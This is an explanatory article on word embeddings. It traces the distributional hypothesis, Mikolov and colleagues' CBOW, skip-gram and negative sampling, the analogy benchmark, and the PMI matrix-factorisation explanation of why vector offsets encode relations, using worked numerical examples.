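# Word vectors and the geometry of concepts in neural networks

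## What are word vectors, encodings and decoders?

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a word after training on a large body of text. The numbers are the word's coordinates in a space, often one with several hundred dimensions, so we can measure the distance and direction from one word to another. Words with similar meanings tend to lie near each other. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) made the subject widely known with *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. Working at Google, they trained vectors on about six billion words of news and tested whether arithmetic on those vectors could answer questions such as "France is to Paris as Germany is to what?" The ideas behind the work are much older and came from linguistics and psychology.

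### A word as an index and a word as a vector

The simplest way to store a word in a computer is as its position in a vocabulary list. The position identifies the word but doesn't indicate its meaning. In alphabetical order, *cat* is closer to *car* than to *dog*, even though a cat is more like a dog than a car. To feed the position into a neural network, programmers usually turn it into a vector with a 1 in that position and 0 everywhere else. In a three-word vocabulary, *cat* could be (1, 0, 0), *dog* (0, 1, 0) and *car* (0, 0, 1). Every pair of words is then the same distance apart, √2, however large the vocabulary.

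Mikolov and colleagues object that this scheme has "no notion of similarity between words", so whatever a program learns about sentences with *cat* in them does not carry over to sentences with *dog*. They grant that the scheme is simple and robust, and that simple models trained on huge amounts of text had often beaten complex ones trained on less. But some tasks lack that much text. They give the example of speech recognition, where the good transcripts often totaled only millions of words.

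The usual justification for deriving a vector's numbers from text is the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. In *Distributional Structure*, the American linguist Zellig Harris (1954) defined a word's distribution as the sum of all its environments. An environment consists of the other elements that occur around the word, each in its position. Harris compared *oculist*, *eye-doctor* and *lawyer*. The first two occur in almost the same sentences, except for odd ones that contrast the two words. *Lawyer* occurs in some of those sentences too, but people seldom speak of having had their eyes examined by the same lawyer for twenty years. Such a sentence could be true, as Harris points out, but the comparison depends on how rarely it occurs. He concluded that the amount of difference in meaning corresponds roughly to the amount of difference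 in environments.

Harris used the word "roughly" deliberately. He denied that the structure of a language matches any independent structure of meanings one to one, and he doubted that every word has a single or central meaning. In a footnote, he reports that Y. Bar-Hillel, who suggested the oculist example to him, did not believe that anyone could establish distributional correlates of meaning.

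Textbooks sum up the hypothesis with a line from the British linguist J. R. Firth's *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory* (1957): "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Firth noted that we speak of milking cows and of cows giving milk, but not of tigresses or lionesses in this way, and he took this difference to be enough to separate them in meaning from cows. The hypothesis treats two words as similar when they occur near the same other words. *Cow* is therefore similar to *goat*, because both occur near *milk*, but *cow* is not similar to *milk* just because the two occur together.

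Harris and Firth held different theories. In *What company do words keep?*, Brunila and LaViolette (2022) found from a close reading of both that Harris considered only linguistic forms, whereas Firth always began from the situation in which people speak, including who is present, what objects are at hand and what the talk brings about. A model trained on text alone gets none of that context, so its method is much closer to Harris's, even when writers introduce it with Firth's sentence.

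### Counting, distance and angle

The hypothesis becomes a procedure once somebody counts. Suppose that in some text *cat*, *dog* and *car* occur near the words *feed*, *vet* and *drive* this many times (the figures are invented):

| | feed | vet | drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| dog | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| car | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Each row is already a word vector. To compare two rows $u$ and $v$ one can take the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance between the points:

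$$d(u,v)=\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i-v_i)^2}$$

or the cosine of the angle between the two arrows that run from the origin to those points, which goes by the name of cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

For *cat* and *dog*, the numerator is 8·7 + 5·6 + 0·1 = 86 and the lengths are √89 and √86, so the cosine is 86/87.5, or 0.98. *Dog* and *car* share only the context word *drive*, which appears once near *dog*, so their cosine is 9/(9.27·9) = 0.11. *Cat* and *car* share no context words, so their cosine is 0. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. The cosine of two count vectors cannot fall below 0 because counts are never negative, but learned vectors can have negative entries, so their cosine can be as low as −1.

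So far the two measures agree. They come apart when one word is much rarer than another. Add *kitten*, with counts of 2, 1 and 0:

| Pair | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 1.7 | 0.98 |
| cat, kitten | 7.2 | 0.995 |
| dog, car | 12.2 | 0.11 |
| cat, car | 13.0 | 0 |

The Euclidean distance from *cat* to *kitten* is about four times the distance from *cat* to *dog*, only because the text mentions kittens less often. The cosine ignores length and puts *kitten* closest. This is a good reason to prefer the cosine for counts, and Mikolov and colleagues also used it to find the nearest word. The two measures rank all pairs in the same order if one first scales every vector to length 1, because the squared Euclidean distance then equals 2 − 2cos(u, v).

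The choice of columns does matter. If they were *buy*, *wash* and *insure* instead of *feed*, *vet* and *drive*, the rows for *car* and *dog* might well have been similar. This kind of similarity always depends on the set of contexts used, and the natural remedy is to use many, for instance one column for every word in the vocabulary. The rows then become very long and consist mostly of zeros.

Latent semantic analysis (LSA), the main forerunner of the word vectors of 2013, deals with this by compression. It starts from a large table of how often each word occurs in each document. It then uses singular-value decomposition, a standard technique of linear algebra, to replace the long rows with short ones of perhaps a few hundred numbers that reproduce the original table as closely as rows of that length can. Words that occur in similar documents end up with similar short rows, even if they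 seldom share a document. The individual numbers are no longer counts of anything. Brunila and LaViolette place LSA in a wave of such models in the 1990s and note that most of the papers on them did not cite Harris or Firth. The two linguists became standard references only after the success of the 2013 vectors, so the distributional hypothesis looks more like a later justification for the field's methods than their source.

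### Similar words, and constant relations

Two different claims about word vectors often travel together. One is that similar words are close. The other is that some relations between words appear as roughly constant offsets, where an offset is the difference between two vectors, such as vector(Paris) minus vector(France). If the offset from France to Paris is about the same as the offset from Germany to Berlin, the four words form a parallelogram:

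```
       Paris --------------- Berlin
        /                     /
       /                     /
      /                     /
   France ------------- Germany
```

Three corners of the parallelogram determine the fourth. Under the parallelogram rule, the answer to "A is to B as C is to what?" is therefore the word nearest to B − A + C. With France as A, Paris as B and Germany as C, this means starting at Germany and taking the step that leads from France to Paris.

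Neither claim implies the other, as a few made-up coordinates show. Suppose France is at (0, 0), Germany at (0, 1), Paris at (10, 1) and Berlin at (10, 0). The countries are close together and so are the capitals, as the first claim requires. But Paris minus France plus Germany is (10, 2), and the nearest word to that point is Paris, not Berlin. Now suppose France is at (0, 0), Paris at (0, 1), Germany at (100, 0) and Berlin at (100, 1). The two offsets are identical, so the rule gives exactly Berlin, yet the two countries are a hundred units apart. Evidence for one claim, such as a good score on a test of analogies, is therefore not automatically evidence for the other.

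The parallelogram comes from psychology, where Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) proposed it in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning* as an account of how people solve analogies. They adopted the existing view that concepts are points in a mental space and that people judge two concepts similar when their points are close. They argued that an analogy is a judgement of similarity that depends on direction as well as distance. A is similar to B in the same way, and to the same degree, as C is to D. The ideal answer is therefore at C + B − A, and people are more likely to choose an available answer the closer it is to that point.

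Rumelhart and Abrahamson placed eight kinship terms at the corners of a cube whose three dimensions amount to generation, direct or collateral family, and sex. Suppose *son* is (0, 0, 0), *daughter* is (0, 0, 1) and *uncle* is (1, 1, 0). To answer "son is to daughter as uncle is to what?", we add the difference between *son* and *daughter*, (0, 0, 1), to *uncle* and get (1, 1, 1), the corner for *aunt*.

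The cube was only an illustration, since Rumelhart and Abrahamson had assigned its coordinates themselves. To test the idea, they used a space of 30 mammals that the psychologist Nancy Henley had published in 1969. Henley had asked people to rate the dissimilarity of every pair of animals from 0 to 10, and a scaling program had then found positions in three dimensions whose distances fitted the ratings reasonably well. Rumelhart and Abrahamson gave 35 students thirty analogies made of randomly chosen animals, each with four possible answers at increasing distances from the ideal point. One was "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", for which the students' favourite answer was *cow*. Across the analogies, the nearest answer received 70.9% of first choices, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

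This is decent evidence for the rule in that one domain. But the space was built from human judgements, so similar animals were already close together, and the experiment tested only the part about direction. The students also picked their answers from a list. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which people came up with their own answers, and nearness to the words in the question predicted those answers better than the parallelogram did. The paper's own study suggests that the parallelogram is better at describing which analogies people rate as good than how people come up with them. Nobody rates pairs of words to make word vectors, so if the rule works for them, the parallelograms must have come from the text.

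### Encodings and decoders

All the vectors so far are static, meaning that each word has one vector wherever it occurs. Harris noticed that a person can say "bumped into a pole" after a minor car accident or after a chance meeting with someone from Warsaw. A static model trained on text without capital letters must use one vector for both meanings, some mixture of the post and the person. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, contrast static models such as LSA with transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. A transformer's vectors are contextual. It computes each word's vector from all the text it is processing, so the same word gets different vectors in different sentences.

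A contextual vector exists only while the network runs, so one cannot look it up in a table. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and at each layer the input produces a pattern of activity, with one number for every unit. These numbers form a vector, and the space in which such vectors lie is called a latent space. An encoding is the vector of activity by which a network represents a concept. For instance, when an image classifier processes a photograph of a cat, the encoding of *cat* is the activity at some layer by which the network represents the animal. Each layer has its own latent space, and the geometry can differ from one layer to the next.

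"Decoder" has two meanings. In machine learning it generally means a part of the network. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) uses it for whatever follows the representation, so in a language model the earlier layers are the encoder and the later layers are the decoder. In philosophy, a decoder is a rule that assigns a concept to each encoding, and this is the sense that matters for what an encoding means. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, gives the example of a string of bits that one program can read as a JPEG image and another as an MP3 recording. The bits alone don't determine the content, which depends on the decoding scheme that somebody applies from outside.

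The same problem arises with the counts for *cat*, *dog* and *car* if we remove the labels from the rows. One decoder assigns *cat* to (8, 5, 0), *dog* to (7, 6, 1) and *car* to (0, 0, 9). A second decoder swaps the last two, so that (7, 6, 1) means *car* and (0, 0, 9) means *dog*. Both satisfy the definition of a decoder. The second seems perverse because its encodings for *cat* and *car* have a cosine of 0.98, while its encodings for *cat* and *dog* are at right angles. A similarity-preserving decoder avoids this by assigning similar concepts to encodings that are close together and dissimilar concepts to encodings that are far apart. It takes further argument to establish whether we are justified in requiring this of a decoder, and how many different decoders would meet the requirement.

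The demand would be pointless if networks did not arrange their encodings by similarity. Word vectors are the best place to look for such an arrangement, because each vector comes with its word attached and the training is simple enough to analyse mathematically. The encodings in the middle of a large network have no labels and change with the context, and training adjusts them only through their effect on the network's output. This raises the question of whether these encodings are arranged like word vectors, with *cat* near *dog* and far from *car*, and a constant offset for a relation such as country to capital.

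## What did Mikolov and colleagues build and measure?

Tomas Mikolov published three papers on word vectors in 2013, each with different co-authors. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, he, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig reported constant offsets in the vectors of an existing type of language model. *Efficient Estimation* introduced two models that needed much less computation and a large analogy test for comparing them. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues sped up the training and added vectors for phrases. The ideas build on each other in this order, although Mikolov posted a first version of *Efficient Estimation* on 16 January, before the paper with Yih and Zweig came out at a conference in June.

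### Offsets in a recurrent network

A language model predicts words from the words around them, usually the ones before. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig studied a recurrent neural network, which processes a text one word at a time and feeds the activity of its hidden layer back into that layer at the next step, so earlier words can influence later predictions. Each word enters the network as a vector with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere. Multiplying this vector by the matrix of input weights copies out one row of the matrix, as Rong (2014) explains in *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained*. Each word therefore has its own row, which training adjusts to improve the predictions. These rows are the word vectors, a by-product of learning to predict text.

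Mikolov, Yih and Zweig added and subtracted word vectors. In their most famous example, which Mikolov and colleagues repeat in *Efficient Estimation*, king − man + woman gives a point whose nearest word is *queen*. The three also wrote a set of syntactic questions, such as "big is to bigger as small is to what?", to score the method.

The trouble with the recurrent network was speed. It took about eight weeks to train on 320 million words with a single processor.

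### CBOW and skip-gram

*Efficient Estimation* attributes most of the computation to the non-linear hidden layer. A feedforward language model predicts the next word from a fixed number of earlier ones. With eight earlier words, vectors of 100 numbers and 500 hidden units, the step into the hidden layer alone uses 8 × 100 × 500 = 400,000 weights for every word of training text. Mikolov and colleagues removed this layer. The simpler models might represent the data less precisely, but they hoped that training on far more text would make up for it.

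Their first model, continuous bag-of-words (CBOW), averages the vectors of the four words before and the four words after a missing word, and uses the average to predict that word. It is called a "bag" because averaging discards the order of the words. The other model, skip-gram, uses the middle word to predict each of its neighbours. Given "the cat licked its fur", CBOW would use *the*, *licked*, *its* and *fur* to predict *cat*, while skip-gram would use *cat* to predict each of the other four.

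With 100-dimensional vectors and a vocabulary of a million words, their formulas give about 2,800 operations per word for CBOW and 21,000 for skip-gram with a window of ten words on either side. Both figures depend on an efficient method for computing the output, described below.

Skip-gram uses nearby words more often than distant ones, because distant words usually have less to do with the word in the middle. For each word of the text, the program draws a random number R from 1 to 10 and uses only the R words on either side. An adjacent word is therefore always used, while the tenth word away is used about one time in ten.

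### Two vectors per word, and the cost of the softmax

Skip-gram gives each word $w$ two vectors. The input vector $v_w$ represents the word when it is the centre word, and the output vector $u_w$ represents it when it is a neighbour the model has to predict. Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, give a reason for having both. Words rarely occur next to themselves, so the model should give *dog* a low score as a neighbour of *dog*. With only one vector per word, that score would be the dot product of the vector with itself, which is its squared length and cannot be negative.

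The score for finding word $O$ near word $I$ is the dot product $u_O \cdot v_I$. The basic version of skip-gram turns scores into probabilities with a function named the softmax:

$$p(O\mid I)=\frac{\exp(u_O\cdot v_I)}{\sum_{w=1}^{W}\exp(u_w\cdot v_I)}$$

Here $W$ is the number of words in the vocabulary. Exponentials make every score positive, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let $D$ be the list of all pairs $(I, O)$ in which $O$ really occurs near $I$ in the text. Training looks for the vectors that make the total log probability of these pairs as high as possible:

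$$\sum_{(I,O)\in D}\log p(O\mid I)$$

The problem is the sum in the denominator of the softmax, which runs over the whole vocabulary for every pair of neighbours. Mikolov and colleagues put the size of a typical vocabulary at between a hundred thousand and ten million words. Rong works out that one training step would move the output vector of the real neighbour towards the input vector, by an amount that depends on how far its predicted probability fell short of 1. The step would also move the output vector of every other word away, in proportion to the probability that the model wrongly gave that word. So a single sentence about a cat's fur would require updates for *parliament*, *trombone* and perhaps a million other words, almost all of them minuscule.

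*Efficient Estimation* uses a hierarchical softmax as its shortcut. It arranges the vocabulary as the leaves of a binary tree and computes a word's probability by multiplying the probabilities of the left-or-right choices on the path to it, so the probabilities of all the words still add up to 1. With a million words, this takes around 20 choices, and fewer for common words, which have shorter paths.

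### Negative sampling

*Distributed Representations* gives up on that last property. Mikolov and colleagues wanted good vectors and had no use for the probabilities themselves, so they replaced the prediction task with an easier one, which is to tell real pairs of neighbours from random pairs. For each real pair, the quantity to maximise is:

$$\log\sigma(u_O\cdot v_I)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}_{w_i\sim P_n}\left[\log\sigma(-u_{w_i}\cdot v_I)\right],\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

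The function σ maps any score to a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as the model's probability that a pair is real. The term on the left rises with the score of the pair from the text. The sum on the right covers $k$ noise words, which the program draws at random from a distribution $P_n$. Their scores have a minus sign, so this part rises as the scores fall. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over possible draws, but in practice the program draws $k$ words and uses those.

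Goldberg and Levy note that without the noise words, the model could solve the task by giving every word the same long vector. Every dot product would then be large, so every real pair would get a probability close to 1, but the vectors would contain no information. They also stress that negative sampling has a different objective from the softmax, so it shouldn't be treated as an approximation of the softmax objective.

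Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 noise words per pair worked well for small training sets, and that 2 to 5 could be enough for large ones. They found by trial and error that drawing each word in proportion to its frequency raised to the power 3/4 gave the best results. This makes rare words come up somewhat more often than their frequency would suggest. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give an example in their textbook chapter *Embeddings*, using a vocabulary of two words that make up 99% and 1% of a text. After the adjustment, the chances of drawing them are 97% and 3%.

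### One update for *cat* and *fur*

Suppose the program has reached the pair (cat, fur) and drawn *invoice* and *Tuesday* as noise words. The vectors have only two dimensions, and all the numbers are invented. The input vector of *cat* is (1, 0). The output vectors are (0, 1) for *fur*, (1, −1) for *invoice* and (−1, −1) for *Tuesday*.

The dot products with *cat* are 0, 1 and −1, so σ gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.27. The right answers, or labels, are 1 for *fur* and 0 for the two noise words. Each output vector $u$ then changes according to the rule that Rong derives:

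$$u \leftarrow u-\eta\,(\sigma(u\cdot v)-t)\,v$$

where $t$ is the label, $v$ is the input vector of *cat* and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the steps. With η = 0.1, *fur* moves by +0.05 times the vector of *cat*, *invoice* by −0.073 times and *Tuesday* by −0.027 times. *Tuesday* moves least because the model had already scored it low.

The vector of *cat* changes too, by a sum of contributions from all three words:

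$$v \leftarrow v-\eta\sum_j(\sigma(u_j\cdot v)-t_j)\,u_j$$

If we put in the old output vectors, the new vector for *cat* is about (0.95, 0.15).

| Output word | Label | Vector before | Vector after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 1 | (0, 1) | (0.05, 1) | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| invoice | 0 | (1, −1) | (0.93, −1) | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Tuesday | 0 | (−1, −1) | (−1.03, −1) | 0.27 | 0.24 |

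The update moved all three probabilities slightly in the right direction and changed four vectors instead of a million. Training repeats this for billions of pairs. Rong compares the result to a web of strings in which each word's neighbours pull its vector back and forth until the positions settle.

This update raises the dot product between the input vector of *cat* and the output vector of *fur*. Because the two vectors belong to different sets, this doesn't place the word *cat* next to the word *fur*. Rong adds that "closer" refers here to the dot product, not to Euclidean distance. *Cat* ends up near *dog* among the input vectors because both words occur near *fur*, *vet* and *feed*, so training moves their input vectors toward the same output vectors. After training, people usually keep the input vectors and discard the output vectors, although Jurafsky and Martin mention that some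 add the two together.

### Common words and phrases

*The* occurs near almost everything, so seeing it next to *France* teaches the model very little. Mikolov and colleagues therefore removed many occurrences of common words before training. They discarded each occurrence of a word $w$ with probability

$$P(w)=1-\sqrt{\frac{t}{f(w)}}$$

where $f(w)$ is the word's share of the text and $t$ is a threshold of about 0.00001. A word that makes up 5% of a text would keep only about 1.4% of its occurrences, while a word at or below the threshold would lose none.

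This made training faster. A 300-dimensional skip-gram with five noise words took 14 minutes to train on a billion words of news, down from 38. Mikolov and colleagues also claim that the vectors were significantly more accurate, but the gain depended on the training method. With five noise words, accuracy on the analogy test described below rose only from 59% to 60%, and with fifteen it stayed at 61%. With the hierarchical softmax, it rose from 47% to 55%.

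They also dealt with phrases whose meaning doesn't follow from their parts. The *Boston Globe*, for example, is a newspaper, which can't be worked out from the meanings of *Boston* and *globe*. Their program finds pairs of words that occur together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict, and replaces each pair with a single token. Repeating the process two to four times produces longer phrases such as *New York Times*. On a separate test of 3,218 analogies with phrases, such as "Montreal is to Montreal Canadiens as Toronto is to what?" (the Toronto Maple Leafs), their best model, which used the hierarchical softmax and 33 billion words of text, scored 72%. With 6 billion words the score was 66%.

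### The analogy test

Mikolov and colleagues wrote in *Efficient Estimation* that earlier papers typically evaluated word vectors by printing a few words with their nearest neighbours and leaving readers to judge whether the list was plausible. Such a list can easily show that *France* is near *Italy*. They wanted a harder test that could be scored, so they built one with 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic questions.

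The semantic questions cover five relations. Two pair countries with their capitals, one using well-known capitals and the other using all of them. The others are country and currency, city and state, and male and female words such as *brother* and *sister*. The nine syntactic relations include plurals, past tenses, comparatives and adverbs. Mikolov and colleagues listed pairs by hand and then combined them into questions. For example, 68 American cities and their states yielded about 2,500 questions. Many questions therefore share pairs and are far from independent. Four of the five semantic relations are geographical or national, so the semantic score mostly measures performance on countries, cities and money.

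The program answers each question with the parallelogram rule, but it excludes the three words in the question as possible answers, which raises the scores considerably. Only an exact match with the expected word counts as correct, so a synonym is an error. Mikolov and colleagues thought 100% accuracy was probably impossible, both because of this strict scoring and because the models are given no information about how words are built from stems and endings.

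To compare the models fairly, they trained all of them on the same 320 million words with 640-dimensional vectors:

| Model | Semantic | Syntactic |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 9% | 36% |
| Feedforward network | 23% | 53% |
| CBOW | 24% | 64% |
| Skip-gram | 55% | 59% |

The vocabulary had 82,000 words, so random guesses would almost never be right, and even the recurrent network's 9% semantic score was far above chance. But its vector offsets mainly captured grammatical relations. Skip-gram more than doubled the semantic score of every other model, while CBOW was slightly better at syntax.

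Mikolov and colleagues' comparison with other groups' published word vectors is less informative. Skip-gram scored 53.3% overall and none of the other groups' vectors reached 13%, but skip-gram was trained on 783 million words and some of the others on only 37 million.

Accuracy improved most when text and dimensions grew together. On a version of the test restricted to common words, 50-dimensional CBOW vectors improved from 13.4% to 23.2% as the training text grew from 24 million words to 783 million. With 600 dimensions, the same increase in text raised the score from 24.0% to 50.4%. The best model in the paper, a 1,000-dimensional skip-gram trained on 6 billion words of Google News, scored 66.1% on semantic questions, 65.1% on syntactic questions and 65.6% overall. CBOW at that size reached 57.3% on the semantic questions, so its large deficit in the table above was partly due to too little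 text and too few dimensions, and not only to the way it predicts words.

A table of further examples, from a smaller skip-gram, gives a better feeling for what these scores mean. Some of the answers are impressive, such as *Mozart* to *violinist* on the model of *Einstein* to *scientist*. Others are wrong:

| Example given | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| copper → Cu | zinc → Zn, gold → Au | uranium → plutonium |
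| Berlusconi → Silvio | Sarkozy → Nicolas, Obama → Barack | Putin → Medvedev |
| Microsoft → Ballmer | Apple → Jobs | Google → Yahoo, IBM → McNealy |
| Japan → sushi | Germany → bratwurst | France → tapas |

Mikolov and colleagues estimate that the whole table would score only about 60% by exact match. Among the wrong answers, plutonium is another radioactive metal, Medvedev was another Russian president and Yahoo was another internet company. In these cases the arithmetic produced a related word of the wrong kind, which suggests that the relation contributed less to the answer than plain similarity did.

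When Mikolov and colleagues averaged the offsets of ten word pairs instead of using a single pair, the accuracy of their best models rose by about 10 percentage points. We would expect this if each offset contained a part shared across the relation and a part specific to its two words, since averaging would cancel much of the specific part. It also means that the offset is not strictly constant from pair to pair, and that Paris minus France is a noisy sample of the direction from countries to capitals.

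### Adding two words

*Distributed Representations* reports a different kind of arithmetic that uses only addition. The sum of the vectors for *Russia* and *river* lies near the vector for *Volga River*, and *Germany* plus *capital* lies near *Berlin*. In a short table of such sums, the nearest word to *Czech* plus *currency* is *koruna*, and the nearest to *Vietnam* plus *capital* is *Hanoi*. But for *Russian* plus *river*, *Moscow* is nearest and *Volga River* is second.

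Mikolov and colleagues explain this through the distribution of contexts that each vector predicts. According to the softmax formula, the log probability of a context word $c$ near a word $a$ is $u_c\cdot v_a$ minus a constant that doesn't depend on $c$. If we add the vectors of two words $a$ and $b$, then

$$u_c\cdot(v_a+v_b)=\log p(c\mid a)+\log p(c\mid b)+\text{constant}$$

Adding the logarithms of probabilities corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum of two word vectors gives each context a probability proportional to the product of the probabilities that the two words give it separately. Mikolov and colleagues compare this to logical AND, because the product is high only if both words make the context likely.

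Suppose, with invented figures again, that there are only three possible contexts:

| Context | Near *Russian* | Near *river* | Product | Product, rescaled to sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vodka | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| boat | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Caspian | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.62 |

*Caspian* is the most likely context word for the combination, though not for either word alone. The Volga flows into the Caspian Sea, so texts about the river should mention the sea often. A vector that strongly predicts *Caspian* should therefore lie near the vector for *Volga River*.

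This explains well why a sum of word vectors should be meaningful, but it explains the table less completely. The derivation relies on the softmax, which negative sampling doesn't use, and it assumes that the real contexts of "Volga" resemble the product of the two distributions, which nobody checked. The evidence is five sums with no score, so we can't say how often addition fails.

### Nearness and non-linear networks

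Mikolov and colleagues examined the claim that similar words lie close together much less closely than they examined the offsets. They supported it with a table of nearest neighbours, a kind of evidence they had considered too easy in *Efficient Estimation*. In their largest skip-gram model, the nearest neighbours of *graffiti* are *spray paint*, *taggers* and a misspelling of *graffiti*. In an older set of vectors by Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston, they are *cheesecake*, *gossip* and *dioramas*. The skip-gram's neighbours are strikingly better, but it had learned from some 30 billion words, which they put at two to three orders of magnitude more text than earlier work typically used, so the example doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to the model. Another of their tables gives *Italian explorer* as the nearest phrase to *Vasco de Gama*, who was Portuguese, so a nearest neighbour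 can be closely related to a name without describing the person correctly.

*Efficient Estimation* mentions a more direct use of distance, finding the odd one out in a list by averaging the vectors and picking the word farthest from the average. Mikolov and colleagues report "good accuracy" but give no figure. The vectors were unremarkable on a test of 1,040 sentences, each with one word missing and five options to choose from. Skip-gram alone picked the right word 48% of the time, slightly less often than latent semantic analysis at 49%. Combining it with recurrent networks raised the score to 58.9%, above the previous record of 55.4%. A model can therefore lead on analogies by a wide margin without being especially good at judging which word fits a sentence.

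*Distributed Representations* suggests that non-linear models also tend to learn linear relations between word vectors. Its evidence is that vectors from recurrent networks, which are highly non-linear, get much better at analogies with more training text. This matters because skip-gram computes its scores from dot products and has no non-linear hidden layer, which could by itself explain its linear offsets.

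The scores in *Efficient Estimation* support this only in part. The paper lists recurrent networks of two sizes, which scored 12.7% overall with 80 dimensions and 24.6% with 640. Both were trained on the same 320 million words, so the improvement came from the larger network and not from more text. The feedforward network, which also has a non-linear hidden layer, provides better evidence. It answered 23% of the semantic and 53% of the syntactic questions correctly with 640 dimensions and 320 million words, and 34% and 65% with only 100 dimensions but 6 billion words, so more text did improve the offsets of a non-linear model. But all these vectors are static input weights that come before the non-linear layer, so their offsets are evidence about what that layer receives, and only indirectly about the encodings the network computes.

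## Why does predicting nearby words produce this geometry?

Skip-gram training only raises the scores of words that occur near each other and lowers the scores of random pairs. Its objective has no term for similarity or analogies, so both kinds of structure must come from the statistics of the text and from compression, since a few hundred numbers per word are too few to store those statistics in full.

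### The table that skip-gram compresses

Levy and Goldberg identified the statistics in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014). They are the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of every word $w$ with every possible neighbour $c$:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)P(c)}$$

Here $P(w,c)$ is the share of all pairs in the text that consist of $w$ and $c$, and $P(w)P(c)$ is the share we would expect if the words occurred independently. A PMI of 0 means two words occur together as often as they would by chance, and a PMI of 0.69 means they occur together twice as often as that.

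To see how PMI comes in, take one word $w$ and one neighbour $c$, and write $x$ for their dot product $u_c\cdot v_w$. Each real occurrence of the pair contributes $\log\sigma(x)$ to the objective. The program also draws $c$ as a noise word for $w$, in proportion to $k\,P(w)P(c)$ if it draws noise words by their frequency, and each draw contributes $\log\sigma(-x)$. The part of the objective that depends on $x$ is then

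$$P(w,c)\log\sigma(x)+k\,P(w)P(c)\log\sigma(-x)$$

At the maximum the derivative is zero, so $P(w,c)(1-\sigma(x))=k\,P(w)P(c)\,\sigma(x)$. Since $\sigma(x)/(1-\sigma(x))=e^x$, this gives

$$u_c\cdot v_w=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

With five noise words, $\log k$ is 1.61, so two words that co-occur ten times as often as chance should get a dot product of 2.30 − 1.61 = 0.69. "Factorising" the table means finding two sets of short vectors whose dot products reproduce its cells. Skip-gram does this implicitly, because the program never writes the table down. (Drawing noise words by frequency to the power 3/4, as Mikolov and colleagues did, adds a constant to each column, and none of what follows about differences between rows changes.)

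It's now easy to see why *cat* ends up near *dog*. Stack the output vectors of all words into a matrix $C$. Then $Cv_{cat}$ is the row of the table for *cat*, and

$$C(v_{cat}-v_{dog})=\text{row}_{cat}-\text{row}_{dog}$$

If the output vectors point in enough different directions to span the space, multiplying any vector by $C$ gives a vector at least $m$ times as long, for some fixed $m>0$. The distance between the two word vectors is therefore at most $1/m$ times the distance between their rows, so two words with the same row must get the same vector.

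This is the distributional hypothesis in algebraic form. *What the Vec?* (2018) therefore uses the PMI of two words to measure how related they are, and calls the words similar if their whole PMI rows are alike.

### Too many cells for too few numbers

The derivation assumed that training can set every dot product freely, but it can't. The table for a 10,000-word vocabulary has 100 million cells, while 200-dimensional vectors for those words contain only 2 million numbers. The vectors can therefore only approximate the table, and the geometry depends on which approximation training finds.

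The least-squares solution, which minimises the sum of squared errors over all the cells, is the obvious guess but a very poor one. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) compared it with word2vec vectors trained on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Word2vec got 68.0% of the analogies right, and the least-squares vectors got 8.4%.

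The invented counts for *cat*, *dog* and *car*, 36 pairs in all, show what goes wrong. Their PMI values are:

| | feed | vet | drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.39 | 0.23 | −∞ |
| dog | 0.18 | 0.34 | −1.36 |
| car | −∞ | −∞ | 1.28 |

*Drive* occurred once near *dog* and never near *cat*, and that single occurrence makes the rows for *dog* and *cat* infinitely different. Even without infinities, least squares mostly fits pairs that almost never co-occur. Levy and Goldberg had already found that skip-gram did better than least squares on analogies, and they conjectured that this was because skip-gram weights some cells more than others.

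Karkada and colleagues approximated the objective itself instead of its ideal solution. Near zero, $\log\sigma(x)$ is close to $-\log 2+x/2-x^2/8$. If one substitutes this, uses a single vector per word instead of two, and weights the pairs so that every cell counts equally, the objective becomes an ordinary least-squares problem with a different target:

$$M^\star_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

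For pairs that co-occur about as often as chance, $M^\star$ is almost the same as PMI. But it can never leave the range from −2 to 2. *Cat* and *drive* now get −2 and *dog* and *drive* get −1.18, which is a difference but not an overwhelming one. The results for 200-dimensional vectors were:

| Method | Analogies correct | Agreement with human ratings of word pairs (MEN test) |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 |
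| Training on the approximate objective | 65.1% | 0.755 |
| Direct factorisation of $M^\star$ | 66.3% | 0.755 |
| Factorisation of PMI with negative values set to 0 | 50.6% | 0.740 |
| Factorisation of PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 |

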